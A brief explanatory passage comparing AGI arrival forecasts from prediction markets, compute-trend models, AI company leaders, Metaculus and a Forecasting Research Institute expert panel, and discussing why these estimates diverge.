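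Forecasts for AGI vary by decades. Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from prediction markets and models based on compute trends fall in the 2030s, while leaders of some AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a public prediction site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a different question, with a demanding definition of AGI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100.

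Differing definitions explain part of this range, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training looking at the same data still disagree. The experts may also be adjusting too slowly. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert substantially underestimates the pace of progress.
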